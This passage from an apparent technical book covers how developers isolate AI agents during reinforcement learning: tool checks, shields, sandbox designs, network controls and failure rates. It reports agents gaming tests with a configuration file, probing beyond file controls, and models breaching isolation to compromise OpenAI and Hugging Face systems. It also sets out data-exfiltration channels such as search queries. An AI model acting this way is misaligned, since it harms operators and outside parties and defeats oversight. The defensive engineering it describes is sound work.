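3. A checker looks up the name on the list of permitted tools and compares the arguments with the tool's schema, a formal description of the required fields, their types and the allowed values. A request for 500 results fails here.
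4. The software either runs the call and returns the result, or refuses it and returns an error message. The model reads whichever it gets and continues.

In *EnvACE* (2026), each training example has its own list of tools. A second language model checks each tool call against the list and the schema, then makes up a plausible result, so no real tool runs.

A tool call can match its schema and still fail, for example by naming a file that doesn't exist, so *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes well-formed calls from calls that can run. A call can meet both conditions and still be harmful. If a tool called "run_command" takes a single text argument, every shell command satisfies the schema, and a model limited to that one tool can still act on the whole machine.

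Useful limits on a tool's arguments restrict what a value refers to as well as its type. A file tool can reject paths outside one folder, and a payment tool can reject amounts above a limit. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, groups such measures under least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Its examples are permissions for each tool, credentials that work only for a narrow purpose, and spending caps.

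Another common restriction is to give the model read-only tools, which are meant to return information without changing anything. Where a task requires changes, developers can give the model something harmless to change. For *ToolVerse* (2026), researchers took tool descriptions from existing data and built a small mock database behind each set of tools. Some tools query the database and others update it, but an update only alters a few records in a Python program, so the model can practise cancelling an order without affecting a real customer.

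Developers also have to decide how a refused call affects the reward, because its tokens are still part of the rollout and can influence the weights. *ToolSciVer* (2026) counts unknown tools, wrong argument types and out-of-range coordinates as malformed calls, which add to a penalty. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes ending a rollout early after an unrecoverable error, which also saves computing time. A penalty teaches the model to stay within the rules, but the checker has to enforce them whether or not the model learns them.

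### WebGPT's browser

OpenAI's WebGPT was an early language model that trained with live access to the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, took versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and taught them to answer open-ended questions by looking things up. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question, part of the current page and its own past actions. It then had to issue one of a few commands:

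- search with Bing, Microsoft's search engine
- follow a numbered link on the page
- find some text in the page
- quote a passage for later use as a reference
- scroll up or down, return to the top, or go back a page
- stop browsing, and either write an answer or skip the question

The environment ignored any other text, but each invalid attempt counted towards the maximum number of actions. During RL, the researchers set this maximum randomly between 20 and 100 for each question.

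GPT-3 could not use the command format, so the researchers first collected about 6,000 human demonstrations to train it. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and used most of them to train a reward model to predict those choices. In RL, the reward was mainly the reward model's score for the finished answer.

WebGPT could not fill in forms because it had no command for typing text into a web page. It could send out text only as search queries, and it could open only links that already existed. Nakano and colleagues explain that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia and then quote its own edit as a reliable-looking reference. The human demonstrators never did this, but the researchers expected that RL would probably reinforce the behavior if the model ever tried it by chance.

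The policy gradient shows why they expected this. The reward model scored an answer and its quoted references, so an edit to Wikipedia would have affected the score only by making a claim look well supported. A single accidental edit that led to a high score would have caused a large update because it was rare. Imitating the demonstrators offers limited protection, because it makes an unwanted action improbable at the start of RL but does not rule it out.

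WebGPT never tested this prediction. The three models it mainly evaluates did not use RL. They imitated the demonstrations, produced 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question, depending on the model's size, and kept the answer that the reward model ranked highest. For the largest model, people preferred the top-ranked of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred an RL-trained version's answer to the imitation model's only 58% of the time.

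Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from side effects very low, because the commands did not allow actions like editing Wikipedia and the model seemed far too weak to get around this restriction. They added that developers should face a higher burden of proof as models became more capable, even for web access during training. After the breaches of 2026, OpenAI began cutting off internet access for frontier models in training.

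Some of WebGPT's restrictions were meant to keep the model from copying existing answers, rather than to protect the web. Most of its questions came from discussions on Reddit, so the environment removed search results and links to Reddit and Quora. It also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

### Exploring without doing damage

RL researchers worried about harmful exploration long before language models could browse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research questions, points out that an agent that tries a bad action loses some points in an Atari game but may destroy a robot helicopter. Engineers could program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

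One of the paper's suggestions is simulated exploration, in which the system makes its mistakes in a simulator. Those mistakes can't harm the real world as long as the simulator has no effect on anything outside it. Whether the system also learns to be safe depends on how closely the simulator resembles reality. According to the paper, some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, but a system could learn about dangers in simulation and then act more cautiously outside it.

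Bounded exploration lets the system act freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try almost any action because a person or another program has time to rescue it. The guarantee is stronger than for simulation because it covers real actions, but it assumes that the designers know where the safe region ends and that the rescue works. A disposable copy of a software project gives similar protection when a model writes code. If the developer can restore the copy, they can recover from the model deleting every file, but they can't undo an email it sends.

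Some risk seems unavoidable for a system that must learn everything from experience. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents a negative result about agents meant to become optimal in the long run, and concludes that researchers need to define what safe exploration should achieve. An agent needs information from another source, such as a demonstration, a simulator or a rule, to avoid a fatal action without trying it.

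### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues developed shielding, a way to enforce rules during exploration. A shield is a separate program that uses a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. It can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or check the learner's choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe.

The running example is a 100-litre water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn which water levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second.

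The shield has to act before the tank is nearly full, because a valve that opened a second earlier can't be closed yet. In three seconds, up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out, so from 93 litres the level could reach 99. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed could use up 3.

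The researchers find such limits automatically by treating the problem as a game against the environment. A program finds every state from which the controller can keep obeying the rule forever, whatever the rough model allows the environment to do. The shield permits an action only if every possible result is one of those states. The game for the water tank has 602 states, and the program computed a shield in less than a second.

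The rule holds from the first step of training, whatever learning algorithm the developer uses. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the model of the environment. But the rule can still be broken if that model is wrong. If the pipe could really deliver 3 litres per second, 9 litres could enter after the valve opened at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow even though the shield had worked as designed.

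The shields did not slow learning in the experiments. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and left performance unchanged. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents in small grid worlds, and the agent trained on reward alone, without a shield, reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

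A shield that replaces unsafe actions has to stay on after training. If the learner receives the reward for the safe replacement, training doesn't discourage it from choosing the unsafe action. If it receives a penalty instead, it will probably choose the unsafe action less often, but it isn't guaranteed to stop. A copy of the weights contains only the policy, so it lacks the shield's protection.

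When the rule limits the probability of disaster, a shield may have to block safe behavior even with a perfect model of the environment. Suppose an agent must keep its risk of disaster below 5%. A coin toss sends it down one of two roads, each with a shortcut that ends in disaster 8% of the time. An agent that would take the shortcut on only one road has a 4% risk, which is acceptable, but one that would take it on either road has an 8% risk. A shield based only on the agent's actions cannot distinguish between these agents, because those actions don't show what the agent would have done on the other road. To be safe with every agent, the shield has to block at least one shortcut, even for agents that could have used it within the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that, in general, no safe shield of this kind can permit all safe behavior.

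Researchers have started to build shields for language models. *MENTOR* (2026) describes one that changes the model's next-token probabilities as it writes a tool call, to steer it away from unsafe tools and arguments. Another version gives the model written feedback, which small open-weight models may not follow reliably. In both, a language model must first translate the task description and the tools' outputs into facts that the shield's rules can use. The rules are exact, but a wrong translation can still let the wrong call through.

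### Harmless actions in combination

Checking actions one at a time can miss what they do together. For example, a model with one tool for reading files and another for searching the web can send what it reads in a file to the search company by including it in a query. A developer might still call both tools read-only, because neither changes anything on the model's machine.

A query of only 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 332 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Choosing one of 64 links carries at most 6 bits, so WebGPT's link command was a much narrower channel than its search command. As with the low-bandwidth oracle, though, small choices add up, and 43 clicks could in principle carry the whole key. Following a link can also change something on the website, since some sites confirm a subscription or cancel a booking when a visitor opens a particular address.

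A checker that tracks earlier actions can deal with part of this. The water-tank shield already has to track when the valve last moved. Similarly, a rule could forbid web searches for the rest of an attempt once the model has opened a confidential file. Such a rule would also block many harmless searches, a trade-off that *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes as recurring, and it would cover only the combinations that the developer has thought of. Keeping confidential files out of the environment is usually more reliable.

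### Skills that a model never practises

Restrictions also limit what a model can learn. If the environment never carries out an action, rewards cannot teach the model when that action is useful. WebGPT could not have become good at filling in forms, however long it trained. If a later product needed that skill, the model would have to practise it somewhere else, possibly on live websites with real customers. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses self-driving cars that learn in simulation and argues that, however well a system trains in a sandbox, some risk remains that it will do something extremely harmful after deployment.

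This is a good reason not to make the action space smaller than the task requires, but it doesn't justify letting the model's actions affect systems outside the sandbox. The model can practise with mock tools, and it misses only what those tools fail to reproduce. For example, a simulated shop may never run out of stock in the middle of an order.

Forbidding an action in RL does not reliably prevent a model from having the skill. A model that is barred from submitting web forms, for example, may already have learned from its pretraining text how to write code that submits them. Restricting the action space protects the outside world during training, but a developer who wants a model to lack a skill needs other methods.

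Mock tools work best when a task needs only a few well-defined operations. Programming needs compilers, test suites and thousands of software packages, and a mock shell that handled all of them correctly would be almost as complex as a real computer. Developers therefore usually let the model run real commands and isolate the machine to limit what those commands can affect.

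## Isolated machines for running a model's code

When training a model to repair software, developers typically give each rollout its own sandbox, which they delete when the rollout ends.

### One software-repair rollout

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe the service that creates sandboxes for RL at Amazon. In two weeks of October 2026, it created 3.1 million of them for 122 training runs. Each task comes with a bug report, a copy of the project at a fixed point in its history, a set of tests and an image, which is a packaged file system with the tools and libraries that the project needs. A rollout then goes through these steps:

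1. An agent worker, the program that manages the attempt, asks for a sandbox. The service starts one from the task's image and hands it over once a small program inside has passed a health check.
2. The worker sends the bug report to the model, runs the model's commands in the sandbox and returns their output.
3. When the model stops, the training software extracts a patch, which is a list of the changes to the project's files.
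4. The training software applies the patch in a second sandbox, made from the same image, and runs the official tests there to produce the reward.
5. It releases both sandboxes and sends the reward to the program that updates the weights.

The model runs outside the sandbox, on GPU servers with the specialised chips that training needs. Only its commands reach the sandbox, so a command that deletes every file there leaves the weights untouched.

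The second sandbox protects the score because it receives only the patch. If the model has replaced a testing tool in its own sandbox, by accident or otherwise, the replacement doesn't affect the tests. The patch itself can still interfere with them. An earlier agent at Amazon got around the tests by adding a configuration file for the testing tool, so the training software now leaves such files out of the patch.

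Creating a sandbox took a median of 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds when it had to download the image. In sampled runs, the sandbox was idle for 74% to 91% of its lifetime while the model wrote the next command.

Deleting a sandbox is the simplest way to ensure that nothing carries over to the next rollout. Resetting one can be faster but is easy to do incompletely. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of a project, can restore the project's own files, but it doesn't undo changes to installed packages, system settings or background programs. When Amazon's service reuses a grading sandbox, it therefore compares a list of these things with a record from when the sandbox was new, and restores or deletes the sandbox if they differ. The check misses changes to anything not on the list. On one set of tasks, only 8 of 64,199 checks led to a new sandbox. On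 another, 23.7% did, often because the tests had rebuilt some of the project's files.

Some training methods need to return to the middle of an attempt and try a different command from there. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that saves files and running programs for this purpose. In its test workload, a single search through possible repairs saved the sandbox's state about 26 times and restored a saved state about 28 times.

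### What a sandbox shares with its host

Programs can't open a file or send data over a network by themselves. They have to make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Types of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel receives these calls.

Containers run on the host machine's own kernel, which gives each container a separate view of files, processes and network connections and can limit its memory and processor time. Because the containers share that kernel, a command that triggers a kernel bug in one of them can stop them all or, in the worst case, give the model's code control of the host.

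Google's gVisor adds a layer between a container and the host's kernel. A program called Sentry intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, while a second program, Gofer, passes file requests to the host. The isolation is weaker than a virtual machine's, according to *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025), because the host's kernel still handles some of the calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a deployment of healthcare agents, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% more overhead to sequential file reads. The delay hardly mattered because those agents spent most of their time waiting for a model, but it would probably matter more for a task that compiles a large project.

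A microVM has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, controls its access to the hardware. If the model's code crashes the kernel, only its own sandbox stops. To take over the host, the code would have to break through the hypervisor as well. Firecracker is a widely used microVM system. Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine and creates a container inside it, which *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) describes as a way to combine a hypervisor with the convenience of container tools. The sandbox service in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) initially used only gVisor, then moved some of its sandboxes to Kata because Kata runs a real Linux kernel, which matches Linux behavior more closely than gVisor's imitation.

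Full virtual machines can run a complete commercial operating system, such as Android, and programs with graphical windows. They use the most resources.

Function-call workers on DeepSeek's DSec platform are containers kept running for short jobs. A worker runs a piece of code, returns the result, and makes what Huang and colleagues call a "best-effort" attempt to clean up, so something from one job could remain during the next. However, "function call" describes how developers submit the work, and the isolation depends on the runtime that executes it. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes a function-call service that runs its jobs under gVisor or Kata and still reports a startup time of 100 milliseconds.

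| Type of sandbox | What it shares | Startup | Cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-call worker | A kernel with other workers, and a file system with earlier jobs | Almost none, because the worker is already running | Lowest | Competition programming, compiling, testing GPU code |
| Container | A kernel with the other containers on its host | 1.5 to 2.5 seconds in tests by Yan and colleagues | Low | Software repair, general use of tools |
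| Container with gVisor | The host's kernel, but only for some system calls | 100 milliseconds in *Every Step Evolves* | Slower file access | Untrusted code that needs only common Linux functions |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the hardware | 0.08 seconds from a saved copy in tests by Yan and colleagues, but usually slower than a container | More memory | Security tasks, operating a computer |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | Usually the slowest | Highest | Android, graphical programs |

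These startup times can be compared only roughly because they come from different machines and measure slightly different things, but preparation seems to affect startup more than the strength of the isolation does. A microVM restored from a saved copy was ready sooner than a new container, and a missing image delayed Amazon's containers by about 13 seconds. Starting thousands of sandboxes is also harder than starting one quickly. When Yan and colleagues requested 10,000 at once, the microVM system delivered 7,740 working sandboxes in one run and 8,860 in another, while Amazon's container service delivered all 10,000. Yan and colleagues had spent more time tuning their own service, and they note that they may have set up the others poorly.

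Memory is a stronger reason to choose containers. DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers on one machine, compared with up to 800 microVMs. Many rented cloud machines are also virtual machines themselves, so using microVMs requires either support for running one virtual machine inside another or a whole physical server instead. Yan and colleagues cite this as a reason to use containers with a shared kernel.

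### The Codex sandbox

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early programming model Codex, describes the sandbox the company used to test untrusted programs, including ones the model wrote. These programs could do damage, according to the paper, because generated programs are often wrong and the intent of publicly available ones is unknown. The sandbox was meant to stop a program from changing the host, leaving anything behind on it, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out.

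The researchers relied mainly on gVisor to protect the host, because ordinary containers can share too much with it. A firewall blocked all connections in and out except those that controlled the experiment. It used eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checking programs inside the kernel.

Later systems use mostly what this design already contains, and the workload has changed more than the tools. The Codex sandbox ran finished programs against unit tests, whereas a container on DSec typically lasts 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. In that time, the model can read an error message and try something else, which gives it many more chances to run into a weak point.

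### DeepSeek's platform

DeepSeek has used DSec for all the sandboxes in its RL training and evaluation from DeepSeek V3.2 to V4.1. DSec separates GPU servers, which the company trusts, from sandboxes, which run model-written code and may have access to outside networks. The API server provides the only permitted path between them.

To run a command, the training software sends it to the API server, which forwards it to the physical machine that holds the sandbox. A program on that machine passes it to a proxy inside the sandbox, and the proxy passes it to a shell. The output returns by the same route. Code that took over a sandbox would therefore have no direct network route to the servers that train the model. A flaw in the API server could be serious because everything passes through it, but one service is easier to inspect and harden than a network of direct connections.

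Containers on DSec run inside full virtual machines. Containers in the same virtual machine share a kernel, but code that escaped its container would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the physical host.

Further controls apply inside this structure:

- Each task has its own network rules. For example, a task may download Python packages but not JavaScript ones. An eBPF program for each sandbox checks every connection's address, port and protocol against an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations. The training software can change the rules between stages of a task.
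- AppArmor, a Linux security feature, limits which files and sockets a process can use. (A socket is a connection point through which programs exchange data.) The limits hold even if the model's commands run as root, the account that normally has full control of a Linux system.
- DeepSeek has AI agents build many of the training environments, and these builders may leave answers behind in the files. Builders and models in training therefore use separate accounts, and DeepSeek removes leftover data before it packages an environment.

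DeepSeek regularly interrupts training jobs so that other work can use the GPUs. The program that managed a rollout used to run inside the training job and stopped with it. The sandbox survived, but DeepSeek had to rebuild the lost state from a log of commands. Since V4.1, the program has run in its own container on DSec. When a job stops, DSec freezes its containers and saves its microVMs to storage, and any later request resumes them.

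### The arithmetic of scale

One unit of DSec has about 160 machines. It serves about 3 million sandboxes a day and has supported over 380,000 at once. DeepSeek runs several such units.

The platform creates three million sandboxes a day, or about 35 per second on average. It has created more than 5,000 in a single second, because one training or evaluation job may request 32,000 at once. The sandboxes can be packed so densely because about 90% of them use no more than 5% of the processor time they requested.

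At this scale, very rare failures become routine. Suppose that one sandbox in a million fails to contain what runs inside it. This is a made-up rate, since no developer seems to have published a real one. At 3 million sandboxes a day, one unit would then see

3,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 3 failures per day

or about 1,100 a year. To expect only one failure a year, the developer would need a rate of about one in 1.1 billion. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing in advance, because even a million clean tests would say little about it.

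The type of sandbox determines how far each failure spreads. Suppose there are three kernel crashes a day, whichever type is used. A crash in a microVM ends one rollout, so the three crashes end three rollouts. If 3,200 containers share one kernel, each crash ends all of their rollouts, so the three crashes end 9,600, or 0.32% of the day's total.

These calculations optimistically assume that failures are independent. All the sandboxes in a training run receive commands from the same model, and many of the attempts are at the same task. If a task leads the model to run a command that crashes the kernel, the crash is likely to happen repeatedly on the same day.

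### Damage without intent

Several of DSec's failures began with commands that a careless human programmer might also have run. In one case, a model started an ordinary file search at the top of the file system instead of in the project's folder. The search reached special files through which Linux exposes data about the kernel. Reading one of them triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

Another task required a model to attack a separate target machine, but the attack commands ran in the model's own container by mistake and crashed the kernel there. In another case, a model started a program that prints the same text forever. DSec records the output of commands so that the training software can collect it later, and the recording grew to tens of gigabytes. Amazon's service prevents this problem by limiting how much output it stores.

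Huang and colleagues also report that agents looked for answers in unintended places, and that one attempt to get around the file controls corrupted a file system so badly that it shut down.

DeepSeek's network rules would not have prevented the crashes, because reading a local file doesn't require a network. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their access controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs. Separate kernels help regardless of what causes the crash. Keeping different users' sandboxes apart also helps by limiting how many people one crash affects, but DeepSeek then fits fewer sandboxes on each machine.

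### The pull towards lighter sandboxes

Every layer of isolation uses some time or memory, and an RL run repeats that overhead thousands or millions of times. Several research groups have asked how much isolation RL needs.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs code without containers. Each rollout gets a private folder, and two Linux features make that folder look like the whole file system to the model's commands. For each task, the researchers store a set of Python packages, usually about 100 megabytes, instead of a complete container image. This reduced storage from 295 to 13.5 gigabytes for one collection of tasks and from 605 to 89 gigabytes for another. For a model with 3 billion weights, average setup time fell from 89 seconds to 24, and average rollout time fell from 367 seconds to 273.

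Models trained in the lighter sandboxes performed about as well as those trained in containers. Of two models with 3 billion weights, the one trained in containers rose from 5.2% to 8.6% on a standard set of software-repair tasks, and the one trained in the lighter sandboxes rose from 5.8% to 9.2%. The lighter sandboxes lost their speed advantage with 256 rollouts on a single machine, taking 551 seconds compared with 431 for containers. They also suit fewer tasks. The researchers kept about 20,000 tasks from a collection of 50,000 because the others needed more than the default installation commands.

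These sandboxes provide weaker separation than containers. The rollouts share one kernel, as containers do, but also some of the host's system folders. The summary of *SWE-MiniSandbox* says that the method works "without sacrificing isolation", but its limitations section describes the boundary as lighter than a container's and less suitable for untrusted or potentially malicious code. This restriction matters because the Codex paper treated all model-written code as untrusted. By its own account, *SWE-MiniSandbox* keeps cooperative rollouts out of each other's files, and a developer who also needs a security boundary has to put one around it.

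*NitroBox* keeps more of the container's structure but removes the central program that usually manages containers, so each sandbox starts and stops independently. It created sandboxes 10.6 times faster than Docker, the most common container software, reset them 24.6 times faster and deleted them 19.1 times faster. Training a model with 32 billion weights took 28.4 hours instead of 40.6, or 30% less time, and the model's success rate on its tasks was the same.

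To get this speed, its designers dropped features they considered unnecessary for RL, including multi-tenancy, the ability to keep several users' work apart on shared machines. They claim to preserve the security guarantees that RL training needs, but whether they do depends on who else uses the machine. Losing multi-tenancy matters little if all the machine's sandboxes belong to one training run. On a cluster like DeepSeek's, where many jobs run side by side, the separation between users helps contain a crash.

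A software package with the same name, PyPI's *nitrobox*, shows that fast sandboxes can include some protections. Its sandboxes share the host's kernel, but by default they filter system calls and remove special privileges. Amazon's containers have no such filter, and the model's commands run in them as root. However, recent versions of Ubuntu, a common type of Linux, block a feature that the package needs, and users following its instructions turn off this protection for the whole machine.

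Removing the central program can improve security. Docker's effectively has full control of the host, so many shared research clusters forbid it. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from the chip company NVIDIA whose containers run with an ordinary user's rights and can be cut off from outside networks.

The case for lighter isolation depends on how much time it would save a developer. In the container runs that Yuan and colleagues measured, setup took about a quarter of each rollout. At Amazon, waiting for a sandbox to run the model's commands took at most 0.9% of the time per training step, and waiting for a fresh grading sandbox took 4.5% to 6.8%. The difference seems to be mainly because Amazon's training continues with finished rollouts while others are still waiting. In three groups of Amazon's runs, the sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as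 the GPUs, so a large developer would save little money by weakening them.

DeepSeek also reduced the time and memory that sandboxes need without removing an isolation boundary. Sandboxes typically read only a small part of their image, 4% to 13% in the samples that Huang and colleagues measured, so DSec fetches data only when a program needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers, this cut the time to finish the work from more than 60 minutes to about 35. Letting microVMs share one copy of common files in memory reduced peak memory use by 40%. This sharing slightly weakens the separation between sandboxes, since one sandbox could in principle detect what another has recently read.

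Smaller teams have fewer options. Verma observes in *What Broke & Why*, a book covering training runs on one or a few GPUs, that a team's budget changes which problems it meets first and which solutions it can afford. A university group without permission to run containers may have to choose between using a private folder for isolation and doing no RL on software tasks. Such a group could sensibly compromise by running many light sandboxes inside one virtual machine that contains nothing valuable. The rollouts could then disturb each other, but not the rest of the cluster.

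### Testing the sandbox itself

A sandbox that fully contains a model's code can still produce the wrong rewards in training. Yan and colleagues ran the known correct repairs for 500 tasks under different conditions, and 15 of them passed under some conditions and failed under others. For 11 of these, blocking outbound network traffic was enough to change the result. A model that wrote one of those repairs with the network blocked could get a reward of zero for a correct answer.

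Before training, Amazon's service now checks that each task's tests accept the correct repair and reject an empty patch. Two tasks accepted the empty patch, so the model could have earned the full reward without changing any code. During grading, the training software also repeats a test run if it detects a machine fault, so that the fault does not count as a wrong answer.

Verma also recommends checking the surrounding software early. If every reward is zero, the first things to check are whether scores vary within a group, whether the program extracts the answer correctly, and whether the formatting reward works. If some rewards are positive but the model never improves, the first thing to check is whether it can reach a solution at all. In a sealed container, it may be unable to because a package that the tests need is missing.

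The security rules need the same kind of test. Amazon's engineers found that an unrelated program on the cluster could send commands to sandboxes that were blocked from sending traffic out. In a grading sandbox, such commands could have changed the reward. The service now requires a separate password-like token for each sandbox and accepts connections only from the training job and the host machine. In another check, six sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access all reached the internet, because the software that created them had never installed the rule to block it. The service now rejects that label unless it installs the matching network rules itself.

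## Network access and the offline web

Many RL environments have a network connection because their tasks need one. A model learning to program may have to download a missing package, and a model learning to browse needs pages to open. But the connection also means that the model's mistakes can affect other people's computers, and OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2026 rebuilding its training to address that problem.

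### What training uses a network for

Software tasks use a network mainly to download packages, and Amazon's engineers found that some correct repairs fail their tests without network access. Research tasks need a search engine. For tasks on websites, the model needs to practise on something that responds like a website.

The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that operates a browser and other software for its user. OpenAI gave the model tools without telling it when to use each one, let it attempt difficult tasks on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, and scored the results. If 100,000 of these machines each opened 20 live web pages per attempt, one round of attempts would send two million requests to other people's websites.

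A training job also has connections that the model never needs. Metrics programs send numbers such as the average reward to a dashboard, logging programs record what happened, and authentication services check the identity of anyone who asks for access. If an outside company runs one of these services, the cluster needs a route to it. Cutting every such route would make the job harder to supervise, because an alert has to leave the cluster before someone elsewhere can respond to it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, OpenAI keeps some connections because it needs them to operate and monitor experiments.

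### Choosing what the model can reach

Live access is the most realistic option, because pages change, forms work and searches sometimes return poor results. It also makes training hard to repeat, since the same search may return different pages next week. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI acknowledges a live connection helps to teach browsing but also gives a capable, misaligned agent (one whose aims differ from its developers') a way to affect systems outside OpenAI's control.

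An allowlist limits live access to chosen destinations, but it doesn't control what those sites do with a request. If a permitted site lets visitors post comments or upload files, the model can reach whoever reads them. If the site fetches other pages on a visitor's behalf, the model may be able to reach those pages too.

A mirror is an internal copy of an outside service, usually a software package repository. Developers can fill it in advance and then disconnect it, but they have to predict which packages the tasks will need. A mirror that fetches missing packages on request is easier to maintain, but it has its own internet connection, and code that took over the mirror would gain access to it.

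An offline web is a set of pages that the developer saved earlier, indexed so that the model can search them. When the model's browser requests an address, a local server returns the saved page or an error. This works well for reading, but less well for tasks in which the pages depend on what the visitor does. A shop with 20 products has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible baskets even with at most one of each product, and no archive will hold a page for every basket. For such tasks, developers need a working imitation of the shop, like the mock databases in *ToolVerse*.

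A language model can also simulate the website or search engine by writing a plausible response to each request. This provides responses that no archive contains, but they may be false.

| Option | Realism | Main cost | What the model can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live access | Highest | Search fees, and results that change from day to day | Any site that accepts its requests |
| Allowlist | High on permitted sites | Keeping the list complete and up to date | Permitted sites, and anything they pass on |
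| Internal mirror | High for packages, which may be old | Storage and updates | The mirror, and the internet if the mirror has a connection and a flaw |
| Stored pages | High for reading, low for forms and accounts | Collecting and indexing the pages | The server that holds them |
| Simulated service | Varies with the simulator | Computing time for a second model | The simulator's server |
| No network | Low for online tasks | Preparing everything in advance | The sandbox's own machine, and its neighbours if isolation fails |

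The last column assumes that the network enforces the choice. A stored copy of a website doesn't prevent a model from contacting the real one if a route exists.

### Simulated search and simulated websites

In 2025, two research groups tested how much a model can learn from simulated services. Both mainly wanted cheaper training, but their results also bear on how much live access a developer needs.

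*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search without using a real search engine during training. A second language model, fine-tuned to imitate a search engine, writes a few short documents in response to each query. A small change to its instructions determines whether the documents are useful or misleading. The instructions also include the original question and its correct answer, so the simulator can write a useful document on a subject it knows little about.

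During RL, the simulator returns misleading documents more and more often. If p₀ is their probability at the start and p₁ their probability at the end, then at step i of m it is

p = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × (4^(i/m) − 1) ÷ 3

For example, if the probability rises from 0 to 0.5, it is only about 0.17 halfway through training. The model therefore learns the format of a search while most results are good, and sees the hardest material late.

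A simulator with 3 billion weights was enough to teach models to search. Models trained with a 7-billion-weight simulator performed about as well as models trained with a real search engine, and those trained with a 14-billion-weight simulator performed slightly better, probably in part because the researchers could control how difficult the simulated results were. About 64,000 queries to a paid search service cost $587, compared with $71 for the computing time of the largest simulator. The test was narrow, though, because the models only had to answer questions from short texts and didn't have to log in, fill in a form or recover from a page that failed to load.

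In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated whole environments with a system called DreamGym. After each action, a language model reasons about what should happen next, then writes the new state and the reward. To keep its answers consistent, the model uses a store of earlier interactions, which starts with real ones and grows during training. DreamGym also generates new tasks and prioritises those on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because the agent would learn nothing from a group of attempts that all received the same score.

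On WebArena, a set of tasks on working imitations of websites, DreamGym's agents beat every comparison method by more than 30%. In environments where ordinary RL was possible but expensive, agents trained only on simulated interactions matched agents trained in the real environment. Agents trained first in simulation and then in the real environment did better still, and needed far fewer real interactions than agents trained there from the start.

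Simulation seems able to replace much of the live practice, but perhaps not the last part. It also has a drawback that the success rates don't show. In DreamGym, the simulator generates both the pages and the rewards, so an agent can be rewarded for behavior that relies on the simulator's mistakes about how websites work and doesn't help on a real site.

### The July breach and the single-failure rule

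OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company immediately paused its most capable models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of job before letting it restart. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

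The August post also says OpenAI designed the new network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service does not, by itself, open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. A mirror with its own internet connection would not meet this design goal if it were the only barrier between a sandbox and the internet.

The value of a second barrier depends on whether the two barriers can fail together. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of failing during a run. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 runs. Now suppose that one in ten failures of the inner barrier comes from a mistake that also disables the outer one, such as an error in a settings file they share. The probability of a double failure becomes

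0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

which is about eleven times as high. These rates are invented, but they show why it matters that OpenAI also removed shared services and reduced standing privileges, the access rights that an account holds all the time whether or not it needs them.

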